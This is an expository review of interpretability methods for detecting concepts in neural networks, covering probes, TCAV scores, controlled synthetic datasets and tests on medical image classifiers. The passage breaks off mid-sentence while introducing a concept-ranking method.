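# Combining concept-detection methods and controlled datasets to establish which concepts a neural network represents

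## What it takes to say that a network represents a concept

Concept detection is a branch of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks. Researchers use it to find out which properties of the input a network tracks. A concept is any property that recurs across inputs, such as red, striped or past tense. A network's activations are the numbers its units produce, layer by layer, for each input. A researcher who claims that a network represents "red" has usually found something in the activations that correlates with redness. Other explanations often fit the same finding equally well. To address this, researchers have combined methods that fail in different ways, and have worked with data or networks whose true concepts they already know.

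The concept that a unit seems to represent can depend on the dataset used to examine it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) fed large collections of sentences to BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, and read the ten sentences in each collection that most activated a given unit ("neuron") in its final layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences among 164,246 questions from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and others. Among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones opened with a date and then described a historical event. Among 198,085 sentences from novels, they described somebody taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Someone who looked only at the Quora questions could have concluded that the neuron represented song meanings.

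Neuron 221 is not unusual in this respect. The same team found that each neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average across four datasets. They showed annotators sets of ten sentences without revealing whether each set came from the top of a neuron's ranking, the top of a ranking along a random direction (an arbitrary weighted mix of all 768 neurons in the layer), or a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets from neurons, 27 of the 33 from random directions, and 4 of the 29 from random draws. The result for random directions is the damaging one because there is no reason to expect a concept there. The samples are small, and the team checked earlier layers only informally, with similar results.

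Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three sources. Each dataset occupies its own region of activation space, so the top-ranked sentences for a direction come from a different region in each dataset. Within a region, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the neighbours of the top-ranked sentence tend to rank highly too, and ten similar sentences look like a pattern. People also see patterns too readily. One annotator reported 0.56 patterns per direction and another reported 1.6.

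They also distinguish three kinds of concept. A global concept becomes more frequent along some direction, whatever the starting point in the space. A dataset-level concept has a direction that works only in the region where one dataset's sentences lie. A local concept forms a cluster and has no direction. BERT seems to have some global concepts. The team counted how often common words occurred in each fifth of a neuron's activation range. Within any one dataset, the count rose or fell steadily for 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. The trend held in all four datasets for 1.9 percent of pairs, which is still far above chance for four datasets at once. Word counts are a crude proxy for concepts, but by this measure most trends found in one dataset do not hold across the other three.

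### Reading activations and changing them

Reading the top examples is the simplest way to study what a network represents. A more disciplined way is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a labelled concept from activations. Given the activations for a thousand images labelled red or not red, the probe learns a rule for telling them apart. If the rule is linear, it defines a direction in activation space along which red images score high. This direction is called the concept vector, or concept activation vector (CAV), for red. Because a probe needs labels, it can find only concepts that someone thought to label.

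Unsupervised discovery doesn't use labels. Clustering groups inputs whose activations lie close together, and a person then works out what the inputs in each group share. A sparse autoencoder is a second model, trained to reconstruct the first model's activations from a few active units out of many. Each unit, called a latent, has its own direction in activation space. A person or another language model then names the latent by looking at the inputs that activate it most, so the problem of neuron 221 arises again.

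Probes and unsupervised methods leave the network as it is. In an intervention, the researcher changes activations and observes the effect on the output. The researcher can delete activations, replace them with activations from another input ("patching"), or push them along a chosen direction ("steering"). *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of patching. The researcher takes activations from a run on "the capital of Italy is", puts them into a run on "the capital of France is", and sees which of them change the answer from Paris to Rome. The swap locates what differs between the two prompts but gives no information about what they have in common, such as that the answer should be a city.

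### Four claims

"The network represents red" can mean that one can read red from the activations, that the network uses red to produce its output, that some direction responds only to red, or that the finding holds on other data. Evidence for one of these is often presented as evidence for the rest.

Probes and unsupervised methods give evidence about whether one can read a concept from a network's activations. A probe's accuracy means little without a comparison, since a flexible probe can fit labels that have nothing to do with the activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the usual check, a control task, in which one trains the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracts its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. Another comparison is with an untrained network. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of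 AI Interpretability*, trained probes for positive and negative sentiment in film reviews on every layer of BERT and of 100 copies of BERT with randomly reset weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies, although the gap grew in the later layers. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the random copies. The words of a review already carry much of its sentiment, and some of that information survives a pass through random layers. The probes could therefore read sentiment from BERT's activations, but their accuracy was not evidence that BERT had learned to compute it.

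Testing whether a network uses a concept requires intervening on its activations. Activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and a probe will detect these as readily as information the network does use. Barez and colleagues describe a test that removes the probe's direction from the activations and measures how much the network's performance drops. Removal is seldom exact, however, and may leave traces of the concept behind or remove other concepts too. An unchanged output also does not prove that the network ignored the concept, because the network may hold a second copy. Méloux and colleagues give a minimal example in which two units, A and B, both copy an on/off input, and the output is on if either unit is on. Deleting either unit alone leaves the output unchanged, but forcing A on while the input is off turns the output on, which reveals A's role.

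To show that a direction responds only to red, one has to hold redness fixed and vary everything else. A direction labelled with one concept is entangled if it also responds to another. Interventions can also be more or less specific in their effects, which Barez and colleagues score as the share of an intervention's total effect, across target and control behaviours, that falls on the target behaviour. A direction that responds only to red might still change the network's classification of shape when someone steers along it.

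To claim that the finding holds on other data, researchers have to test it on other data, whichever method they use. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend routinely using several datasets. Sharkey and colleagues want probes tested on inputs that differ from the training data in ways that matter for the task.

### Red and triangular

A small example shows why the choice of inputs matters. Suppose every picture is red or blue and shows a triangle or a circle, and a unit in the network detects either red, triangles, or only red triangles.

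| Picture | Red detector | Triangle detector | Red-triangle detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red triangle | on | on | on |
| Red circle | on | off | off |
| Blue triangle | off | on | off |
| Blue circle | off | off | off |

Red triangles and blue circles can't distinguish a red detector, a triangle detector and a red-triangle detector, because all three respond to each image in the same way. A red circle separates the red detector from the other two, and a blue triangle separates the triangle detector from the other two. Either image is enough to tell a red detector from a triangle detector, but both are needed to establish that the unit detects red triangles.

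Suppose the dataset contains only red triangles and blue circles. The labels "red" and "triangle" then coincide on every picture, so a probe for red and a probe for triangle are the same probe. Clustering and sparse autoencoders work from the activations, which are also the same whether the unit detects red or triangles. Interventions do not help either, because forcing the unit on shows what it does to the output, not which property of the picture switches it on. An earlier unit that this one depends on raises the same question if it, too, came on for all the red triangles and none of the blue circles. To tell which property the unit detects, the researcher needs its responses to a red circle and a blue triangle, and has to make those pictures or, in a very small network, work out the responses from the weights.

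Each missing kind of picture doubles the number of on/off rules that fit the observations. If the pictures include no red non-triangles and no triangles of other colors, four rules fit: "red", "triangle", "red and triangle", and "red or triangle". If only one of these kinds is missing, two rules fit.

Real datasets more often have too few examples of some kind than none. In a set of 100 pictures with 49 red triangles, 49 blue circles, one red circle and one blue triangle, a pure triangle detector agrees with the label "red" on 98 of them. A researcher who saw only the accuracy would probably accept it as a detector of red.

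### What agreement between methods is worth

Triangulation means testing one claim with several methods whose likely errors differ. Psychologists developed this approach for tests of ability and personality. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table. Convergent validity requires different methods for the same trait to agree, while discriminant validity requires that measures of different traits not agree too closely. The second requirement matters because scores can correlate merely because they come from the same method. For example, a teacher who likes a pupil may rate her highly for both honesty and diligence.

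In a network, concepts take the place of traits. A probe's scores for red should correlate with the activations of the latent labelled "red". On images in which colour and shape vary independently, they should not correlate with the probe's scores for triangle. If they correlate more strongly with the triangle scores than with the latent, we have learned something about the probe or its training data, but little about how the network represents colour.

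How much agreement is worth can be worked out for an invented case. Suppose that before any test the claim "the network represents this concept" has a probability of 0.5, and that each method gives a positive result for 90 percent of true concepts and 30 percent of false ones. After one positive result the probability is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. If a second method is also positive, and its errors are independent of the first method's, the probability becomes

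0.5 × 0.9² / (0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.3²) = 0.405 / 0.450 = 0.90.

If the second method is wrong exactly when the first is, its result adds no information and the probability stays at 0.75. The prior probability also matters a lot. For a concept with a prior of 0.1, two independent positives give 0.50, and two positives from methods that share their errors give 0.25.

Two methods may make the same error because they use the same images or labels, or because both assume that a concept is a linear direction. A probe and a sparse autoencoder fitted to red triangles and blue circles could agree on "red" and both be wrong, since color and shape always coincide in that data. The two annotators who read the same ten sentences for a BERT neuron could also share an error. Their agreement also has to be compared with the results for random directions. A pattern turned up for 80 percent of neurons and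 82 percent of random directions, so finding one is no reason to think that the neuron is special.

Sharkey and colleagues observe that researchers often use one method to suggest a description of a network's component and another to check it, and they count a conflicting description as a refutation. This seems too strict when the methods are noisy. In the invented case, one positive and one negative result from independent methods lower the probability to 0.30, which is a reason for doubt and for a third test.

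### Identifiability and four ways to go wrong

Méloux and colleagues took their title from a neuroscience study in which the experimenters put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it pictures of people in social situations, and found, with the standard analyses of the time, brain regions that predicted social emotions. To say when an explanation of a network deserves more credence than that, they ask the researcher to fix three things: the questions to put to the network and their weights, the class of admissible explanations, and a measure of error D. The loss of an explanation e is then its average error over the questions q:

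L(e) = E[ D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q) ].

The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest loss, ignoring differences that everyone agrees are unimportant, such as a rotation of the activation space. In the picture example, the explanations are the three detectors, the questions are pictures, and D is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. If the dataset contains only red triangles and blue circles, all three detectors have zero loss, and adding more such pictures would not change that, so an honest report would list all three. If it contains all four combinations of color and shape, only one detector still has zero loss.

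The same framework yields four types of failure:

- Estimation error comes from finite data. A probe fitted to forty images may point somewhere else after another forty.
- Misspecification means that no admissible explanation fits well, as when a researcher looks for a direction and the concept exists only as a local cluster.
- Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
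- The last type is a mismatch between what somebody measured and what they claim, for example when a probe's accuracy appears as evidence that the network uses the concept.

More data of the same sort reduces estimation error but leaves the other three unchanged. Méloux and colleagues regard non-identifiability as the common cause of the field's false findings. This is clearly right for the missing red circles. Their own sentiment probes look more like a case of mismatch, since the accuracy was real but did not show that training had produced it.

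### Knowing the answer in advance

The figures of 90 and 30 percent in the calculation were invented, and nobody knows the real ones for an ordinary network. Measuring them requires cases where the right answer is known, and these come in two quite different kinds.

Ground truth in the data means that the experimenter knows which concepts each input contains, as with shapes drawn by a computer. The experimenter can then produce red circles and blue triangles at will to check whether a direction for red also responds to triangles. Knowing what the inputs contain does not show which of those concepts the network retains. A network trained to sort shapes may discard colour in its early layers, in which case failing to find "red" in later layers is not an error.

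Ground truth in the network means that the experimenter knows which concepts the network computes or stores, because somebody built or trained it to do so and then checked. Sharkey and colleagues list several ways to do this: writing the weights of a toy network by hand, compiling a simple program into weights, or enforcing a chosen structure during training. The experimenter can then count the concepts that a method misses and those it falsely detects. However, these networks are mostly small, and methods that work on them may fail on the large models that people want to understand.

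When the true concepts are unknown, researchers can't measure how well a method recovers them, so they use a substitute score, called a proxy metric. For a sparse autoencoder, this might be how accurately it reconstructs the activations. Researchers can test whether a better score goes with better recovery only where the true concepts are known.

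## Testing concept vectors on coloured shapes with a controlled correlation

Drawing an image oneself is the easiest way to know which concepts it contains. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) wrote a program that draws coloured shapes, and used the resulting dataset, Elements, to check what concept vectors respond to. In the simple version, each image shows four objects on a canvas of 256 by 256 pixels. Every object is red, green or blue; a square, circle, triangle or plus sign; and solid, spotted or striped. Size, brightness, position and the placement of the texture also vary. The standard version has six colours and adds a cross to the shapes.

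Each class is a combination of two or three of these properties, such as "striped triangles" or "spotted blue circles". The simple version has 69 classes (33 pairs and 36 triples), and an image belongs to every class it contains an example of. Nicolson and colleagues trained small convolutional networks, which apply the same filters across the whole image, until accuracy on the training images passed 99.99 percent. Accuracy on new images from the standard version was 99.98 percent.

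Such accuracy rules out some shortcuts. A picture with a striped circle and a solid triangle contains stripes and a triangle but no striped triangle, so a network that checked for stripes and triangles separately would get it wrong. Nicolson and colleagues argue that, because every combination has its own class, an accurate network must keep each concept in a form that a linear rule can read just before the output. They conclude that they know how each concept influences the network's answers.

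This claim is slightly too strong. A network with one unit for each of the 36 full combinations could identify striped triangles with perfect accuracy by adding up its units for red, green and blue striped triangles. A probe could still read "red" from the network as a sum of twelve units, even though no step in the network would compute red. Accuracy on Elements establishes what the network outputs for images that the program can draw, but not how it computes those outputs.

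### From a probe to a score

For an image x, let a = g(x) be the activations at some layer, and let h(a) be the network's raw output for one class, where a value above zero means "yes". A linear probe for a concept looks for a vector v and a number b such that

a · v + b > 0 for images with the concept, and a · v + b ≤ 0 for images without it.

The vector v is the concept vector. For "red", each positive image contains four red objects, and the negative images are random draws from the dataset. To test whether the class depends on red, one asks how fast the output rises as the activations move along v. This is the directional derivative,

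S(x) = ∇h(g(x)) · v,

where ∇h lists how strongly the output responds to each unit for that image. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method that Been Kim and colleagues published in 2018, turns the derivatives into one score for a whole class:

TCAV = (number of images in the class with S(x) > 0) / (number of images in the class).

Suppose a layer has two units, the concept vector is v = (0.6, 0.8), and a class has four images whose values of ∇h are (2, −1), (1, −1), (0.5, 0) and (−1, 2). The derivatives along v are 0.4, −0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. Taking the derivative amounts to making a very small intervention, so the score is evidence about whether the network uses the concept. But the score depends only on the signs of the derivatives, so it would still be 0.75 if they were all a hundred times smaller.

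Nicolson and colleagues also compared each concept's scores with those of random vectors. They trained 30 vectors per concept, each with the same positive images and a fresh random set of negatives. They trained the random vectors to separate one random set of images from another. The average score of these random vectors, the null, is usually close to 0.5. A concept counts as significant if a t-test finds that its mean score differs from the null with p below 0.01.

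### Tying red to triangles

Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of the simple dataset to see how a correlation affects concept vectors. In the independent set, every combination of colour, shape and texture is equally likely. In the one-way set, only triangles can be red, though triangles can still be green or blue. In the two-way set, all red objects are triangles and all triangles are red.

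Nicolson and colleagues compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. With the independent set, the vectors for red and triangle showed no positive association. Their similarity was slightly positive with the one-way set, and with the two-way set it was close to that between two vectors for the same concept. Nicolson and colleagues take the trend to reflect the growing association between red and triangle.

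Some of this association comes from the images used to train the vectors and may have little to do with the network. A "red" picture contains four red objects whose shapes and textures occur in the dataset, so under the one-way rule all four must be triangles. The probe therefore learns to separate pictures of red triangles from random pictures, and it will probably put some weight on triangles even if the network keeps colour and shape separate. In the two-way set, the positive pictures for red and for triangle are of exactly the same kind.

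The same doubt applies to another of their findings. Vectors for mutually exclusive concepts, such as red and blue, tended to point in partly opposite directions, and Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the network has encoded "red" as also meaning "not blue" and "not green". But the same opposition would appear in a layer with a separate unit for each colour, if the concept vector is the average activation for all-red pictures minus the average for random ones. Random pictures contain more blue than all-red ones do, so the vector for red points away from blue. The similarity between the red and blue vectors would be −0.5 with three equally common colours and −0.2 with six. Nicolson and colleagues did find weaker opposition in the standard version, which has more colours.

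The correlation affects TCAV scores. The class "striped triangles" depends only on stripes and triangles. Only these two concepts had high scores across several layers in the network trained on the independent set, but red also had a high score in the network trained on the one-way set.

A small similarity between vectors is enough to produce such a score. Suppose a layer has separate units for red, triangle and stripes, and the output for "striped triangles" depends only on triangle and stripes, with ∇h = (0, 1, 1) for every image. The derivative along a pure red vector, (1, 0, 0), is zero. With a slight tilt towards triangle, to (0.995, 0.1, 0), the derivative becomes 0.1 for every image and the TCAV score is 1, the highest possible. In a real network ∇h varies between images, so a slight tilt would raise the score by less.

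Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, found false positives of this kind in synthetic images, where they could measure each concept's true importance by intervening on the process that generated the images. When they raised the correlation between an irrelevant concept and a relevant one from 0 to 0.6, the irrelevant concept's importance, as measured by a linear probe, grew 8- to 12-fold. Their remedy, ICON, divides a layer's variance among all the listed concepts at once and assigns any shared variance to the strongest of the concepts that share it. This reduces false positives, but Rane and colleagues acknowledge that the assignment rule is a convention.

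### Does the network ignore red?

Nicolson and colleagues call red's high score misleading. They argue that the network is unlikely to be using red, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test images (out of 5,000) that contain striped triangles. In some of these images the only striped triangles are blue or green, which shows that the network does not need red to answer "yes", but red could still affect its answer when present.

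Consider three possible networks. One responds only to striped triangles. Another accepts any striped object that is triangular or red. The last adds 2 to its raw output when a striped object is red, as additional evidence. Their raw outputs for a picture with a single striped object might be:

| Striped object | Possible in the one-way set | Ignores red | Accepts triangular or red | Adds 2 for red |
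|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue triangle | yes | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Red triangle | yes | +5 | +5 | +7 |
| Blue circle | yes | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Red circle | no | −5 | +5 | −3 |

On every picture that the one-way set allows, all three give the correct answer, so more pictures of that sort would not help.

A picture with a striped red circle and no striped triangle would settle the question. The earlier example of red triangles and blue circles lacked the same kind of picture. One would draw the circle in red and again in blue, keeping everything else fixed, and compare the raw outputs, because the yes/no answers alone would not reveal the network that adds 2. The one-way set contains no red circles, however, so a network trained on it may respond erratically to one. Showing the same pictures to the network trained on the independent set would help.

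Two other tests use only familiar images. The first recolours a striped triangle from red to blue and checks whether the raw output changes more than it does between blue and green. The second intervenes along a cleaner vector, taken from a probe for red trained on pictures of four red triangles against pictures of four blue or green triangles, so that shape is constant, and recomputes the TCAV score. If the score falls to the null, the original score came from the triangle part of the vector. Neither test would reliably identify the network that outputs "yes" for either property, because a striped triangle already gets a "yes" there and redness adds nothing to it, so identifying that network requires the red circle.

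In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* (2023), Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher ran a similar test on a different task. They trained networks to name which of six 3D shapes appear in a picture, and varied the correlation between two of them, the torus (a ring) and the icosphere (a ball made of flat faces). They tested the networks on pictures in which the two shapes occurred independently. Accuracy for the torus stayed high at every correlation. Accuracy for the icosphere fell once the correlation reached about 0.9, or earlier when there was less training data. When the two shapes always occurred together in training, accuracy was 99.5 percent for the torus and 43.1 percent for the icosphere. In one network, trained on half the data with a correlation of 0.89, ordinary test accuracy did not reveal the problem, but deleting icospheres from the pictures did.

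These results suggest that Nicolson and colleagues are probably right about red, although their argument doesn't establish it. If all permitted pairs of colour and shape are equally common in the one-way set, the correlation between red and triangle is 0.5, well below the level at which Heidemann and colleagues found problems with their full training data. But Heidemann and colleagues correlated two shapes, and colour is easier to detect than shape in Elements. Probes detected colours accurately in every layer but did worse on shapes and textures in an early one. A network might therefore rely on red at a lower correlation.

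### Scores that change from layer to layer

A TCAV score is computed for one layer, and scores from different layers can contradict each other. In the standard version of Elements, the concept "cross" scored above the null for the class "solid red squares" in one layer and below it in the next, although probes for shapes were over 93 percent accurate in both. Because the dataset is controlled, we know that a cross is no evidence for a solid red square, so the score above the null is misleading. Ordinary photographs don't allow this check. In ResNet-50, a network trained on the photograph collection ImageNet, scores from one late layer suggested that stripes count in favour of "tiger" and "leopard", while scores from earlier layers suggested that they make no difference.

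To find out how common this is, Nicolson and colleagues counted how many layers fall on the same side of the null:

consistency = | 2 × (share of layers above the null − 0.5) |.

This score is 1 if all layers agree and 0 if they split evenly. If three layers out of four agree, it is 0.5. The mean was 0.841 over 690 pairs of class and concept in Elements, and 0.868 over 96 pairs in ResNet-50, across eight layers. If each of the eight layers fell on a random side, the mean would be about 0.27, so the layers agree a good deal. Still, 23 percent of the scores for Elements and 14 percent of those for ImageNet were at or below 0.5, so anyone who picks a single layer runs a real risk of getting the direction of the effect wrong.

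Nicolson and colleagues trace the disagreement to the way layers transform activations. Let f be the function that carries activations from an earlier layer to a later one. A push u in the earlier layer and a push v in the later one are equivalent for every image only if

f(a + u) = f(a) + v for all a.

Nicolson and colleagues prove that this requires f to be a linear function plus, at most, one that repeats with period u. Ordinary networks don't meet this condition. Many use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding 1 to a unit at 2 raises the result after ReLU by 1, but adding 1 to a unit at −3 leaves the result at zero, so no single vector added in the later layer can match both changes. When they searched for the best-matching vector by optimisation, the mismatch shrank but did not disappear.

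They speculate that vectors in different layers capture different parts of a concept. Images generated to match the "car" vector in ResNet-50 show box-like shapes for early layers and recognisable sections of cars for later ones. The idea seems plausible, but the proof does not directly support it, because two vectors can fail to satisfy the equation and still push the output in the same direction.

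*GCAV* (2025) reports similar swings in another image network, GoogleNet, where every concept tested had a uniformly high score for "zebra" in one layer. It proposes a concept vector that is consistent across layers, which makes the scores much more stable, though stable scores can still be wrong. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers, which guards against an unlucky choice of layer but not against entanglement. The vectors for all layers come from the same pictures, so if those contain only red triangles, every layer's vector for red may tilt towards triangle.

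### Stripes on the left

The program also controls where objects appear, which let Nicolson and colleagues test whether a concept vector can encode position. They trained separate vectors for stripes on the left and stripes on the right, and gave the network classes that depend on location, such as "striped triangles on the left". A network must distinguish left from right to classify these accurately, so a sound method should find a difference between the two vectors.

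TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles on the left" were high for stripes and triangles in general and for both on the left. For stripes and triangles on the right, the scores often did not differ significantly from the null. Of all the experiments on Elements, this one gives the best support for TCAV, because the right answer was known in advance and the scores matched it. Each activation in a convolutional network belongs to a place in the image, so one can also measure how much of a concept vector's length falls in each place. Vectors from left-only pictures had most of their length on the left.

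When objects could appear anywhere, the length was spread evenly only on average over many vectors. For stripes in ResNet-50, each vector had its own patchy pattern, which depended on the random negative images. A researcher who trains one vector for "striped" may therefore get one that detects "striped, mostly towards the top right" without noticing.

### Similar accuracy, different features

Researchers can't redraw a horse in a photograph as a cow and keep the field the same, so Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, looked for other ways to find out what a probe responds to. They used ResNet-50 and 148 kinds of object, and trained each probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without.

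In their central experiment, they trained a probe for a concept such as "horse" and ran it on images without horses until they had collected 50 that it wrongly labelled "horse". They then trained a second probe, without any images of horses, to tell these false positives from ordinary images. On held-out images, where guessing gives 50 percent, the second probes identified the original concept with 74 percent accuracy on average, compared with 81 percent for the standard probes. The mean cosine similarity between the two probes' vectors was 0.62. For two related concepts, sink and toilet, it was 0.44.

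A probe can therefore reach respectable accuracy without any training examples of its concept. The similarity of 0.62 is weaker evidence, because the first probe selected the second probe's training images, which makes the two vectors more similar. Some of the features they share also belong to the animal rather than the background, since a cow mistaken for a horse has legs and a coat, as horses do. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues define spurious features broadly, as any that help to predict the concept without being necessary for it.

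They propose three kinds of measure to use alongside accuracy:

- Hard accuracy is accuracy on images whose backgrounds have been swapped for random ones without the concept. For standard probes it was 55 percent, down from 83 percent on the unaltered images in the same experiment.
- The segmentation score is the share of the positive evidence for the concept that comes from the part of the image where the object is. It averaged 0.16 for standard probes and 0.23 for probes trained to match the object's outline.
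- Augmentation robustness measures how little a change that leaves the concept in place, such as flipping the image, moves the activations along the concept vector. If Δz is the change in activations and v has length 1, the score is 1 minus the average of |v · Δz| / ‖Δz‖.

Hard accuracy is the most informative of these because it is measured on images that break the correlation between object and background, much as a red circle breaks the one between colour and shape. Probes trained on outlines were only 63 percent accurate on normal images, but still 59 percent accurate on the altered ones. Also requiring the probe to give a feature the same weight wherever it appears raised these figures to 73 and 61 percent. Even the best probe was not far above chance on the altered images, although part of the drop may occur because an object pasted onto a random scene looks unnatural.

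The other two measures need more care. A unit late in a convolutional network responds to a wide area of the image, so evidence that seems to come from beside the horse may have come from the horse. High robustness can also mislead, because a vector can be robust as a result of being unrelated to the concept. Robustness was above 0.9 for every method and every change tested, but a random direction in a space of 100,000 dimensions would score about 0.997.

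Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also computed TCAV scores for "dog" across all 1,000 classes of ResNet-50. With every type of probe, moving along the dog vector raised the output for dog breeds about 70 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for most other classes. So these vectors do carry information about dogs, mixed with information about whatever else tends to appear in photographs of dogs.

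## Carrying the tests over to medical images

Unlike the drawings of coloured shapes in Elements, photographs of skin have no full list of the concepts they contain. Nicolson and colleagues still applied the checks they had developed on Elements to a network that classifies skin lesions. They took the task from Yan, Yu and colleagues (2023), who used concept vectors to find and correct a network's reliance on confounders in *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision*. Confounders are features such as rulers, hairs or dark corners that correlate with a diagnosis but are not part of the disease. In the public ISIC collections, dark corners are much more common in images of melanoma than in images of benign lesions, so a network can gain accuracy by detecting them.

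Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ISIC 2019 to recognise melanoma. Its AUC was 0.91, meaning it scored a random melanoma above a random non-melanoma lesion 91 percent of the time. For the probes they used derm7pt, another collection, in which experts have labelled 12 clinical concepts. A lesion's vascular structures, for example, can be regular, irregular or absent. Nicolson and colleagues labelled three possible confounders themselves: dark corners, dark borders and rulers. They used 70 images per concept and repeated the training with 30 random seeds.

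Probes for the clinical concepts were only 50 to 65 percent accurate when the negatives were random images, and guessing would give 50 percent. Accuracy rose to 60 to 75 percent when the negatives were images in which experts had labelled the concept "absent". Probes for the confounders reached 80 to 90 percent. The same team had left out a layer on Elements because some of its probes fell below 90 percent, a standard that none of the clinical probes would have met.

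Random negatives lower the accuracy partly because some of them contain the concept. If a share p of them do, even a perfect detector reaches an accuracy of only 1 − p/2, or 80 percent when p is 0.4. That alone is unlikely to explain accuracies near 50 percent. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that the confounders are easier to detect. This fits the results but doesn't settle whether the network encodes the clinical concepts weakly or 70 images are too few to find them.

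### How negatives change what a vector means

Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, work out how a vector depends on its negatives. If the vector is the average activation for images with the concept minus the average for images without it, its expected value is

E[v] = μ(concept) − μ(negatives).

Changing the negative examples changes the vector as much as changing the positive ones does. Schnoor and colleagues show that ridge regression, a common way to fit a linear probe, gives nearly the same direction when it strongly penalizes large weights.

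Suppose a layer has one unit for visible blood vessels and another for their regularity. The average activations are (1, 0.5) for regular vessels, (1, −0.5) for irregular ones and (0, 0) when there are none. The vectors for "regular" and "irregular" then depend on the negatives as follows:

| Negative images | "Regular" | "Irregular" | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vessels | (1, 0.5) | (1, −0.5) | 0.60 |
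| Equal mix of all three | (0.33, 0.5) | (0.33, −0.5) | −0.38 |
| The opposite kind | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | −1 |

The network is the same in every row. With "no vessels" as the negatives, both vectors mostly mean "there are vessels here".

Nicolson and colleagues found this pattern in the melanoma network. With "absent" negatives, concepts with opposed meanings often had the most similar vectors, although the researchers had expected them to be dissimilar. Regular vascular structures had a similarity of 0.11 with irregular ones and of zero or less with every other concept. The pattern disappeared with random negatives. They attribute it to the shared negatives and conclude that the vectors don't represent the concepts they are labeled with.

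This conclusion is slightly too strong. In the invented layer, the vector (1, 0.5) mixes information about regularity with information about the presence of vessels. Chance can also raise the similarity. If a layer did not distinguish the three groups, two difference vectors computed with the same 70 negatives would still have a similarity of about 0.5, because both would reflect the peculiarities of those images. Nicolson and colleagues compared only vectors from different draws of negatives, which reduces this effect, though draws from one pool of "absent" images may overlap. A probe trained on regular against irregular vessels would test more directly whether the network distinguishes them.

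### Plausible scores from poor vectors

Nicolson and colleagues do not think the TCAV scores of the clinical concepts are meaningful with either set of negatives. The scores were much the same with both sets, although the probes trained with random negatives were barely more accurate than chance. Atypical and irregular features still had high scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would hope, and the layers agreed for many concepts.

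Distrust of concept vectors is justified here because a poor vector can still get a plausible score. Lesions with irregular features are more often melanomas, and a network trained to recognise melanoma separates melanomas from other lesions in its later layers. A probe for "irregular" may therefore detect the network's melanoma classification instead of irregularity. Moving activations along the probe's vector would then raise the output for melanoma even if the network never computed irregularity. Agreement between layers does not rule this out, since the classification is present in several of them. One way to check is to train the probe only on melanomas, some with the irregular feature and some without.

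The vectors for confounders were better but mostly inconclusive. Those for dark corners had most of their length near the corners in early layers, as they should. Those for dark borders were concentrated at the top of the image, which suggested that the training examples were lopsided. Randomly flipping the images improved the accuracy of the probes and made more of the scores significant. But the score for "ruler" was still above the null in one layer and below it in a later one, even though the accuracy of the probes in those layers differed by less than one percentage point. There was weak evidence that the network was sensitive to dark corners.

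### Planting a shortcut in real images

Researchers can recover some ground truth by adding a known correlation to real images. Yan and colleagues assembled ConfDerm, a set of 3,576 skin images in five groups. In one group, all benign training images have dark borders and none of the benign test images do, so a network that relied on borders would fail the test.

Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024) ran a similar test on chest X-rays in *TextCAVs*. They trained a network on data that excluded every patient who had atelectasis (a collapsed lung) but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker. Its AUC for atelectasis was 0.81 on test images with the same bias and 0.68 on ordinary ones, which suggests that it relied on the devices. They then used a model trained on images and captions to turn 5,000 sentences from radiology reports into concept vectors, and ranked the sentences by their effect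 on the network's output. Of the top 50 for atelectasis, 44 referred to devices, compared with 13 for a network trained on the full data. The difference is convincing because the shortcut was known. The 13 are harder to interpret, since the ordinary network may also use devices somewhat.

An auditor usually doesn't know which shortcut to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted hospital tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds in the training images of several networks, including some that read hand and knee X-rays. They counted a network as dependent on a planted feature if adding it to images the network had put in another class moved more than 85 percent of them to the class associated with the feature. TCAV detected the tags and stripes when the researcher tested for them specifically,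 but was less effective for blur. None of the methods reliably revealed a shortcut that the researcher did not already suspect. In a study with 200 participants, only TCAV helped, and it helped only the participants who had been told about a visible shortcut.

### Ranking thousands of words

Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, try to find unsuspected shortcuts by testing a very long list of concepts: 20,000 common English words plus medical terms. Their method, visual concept ranking (VCR), works on models that read images and text and answer in text. They used OpenFlamingo models with openly available weights, because the method needs activations and gradients. For a skin lesion, the prompt ends just before the word "benign" or "malignant", and the output score S is the log-probability of "malignant",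 averaged over its tokens. The method has four steps:

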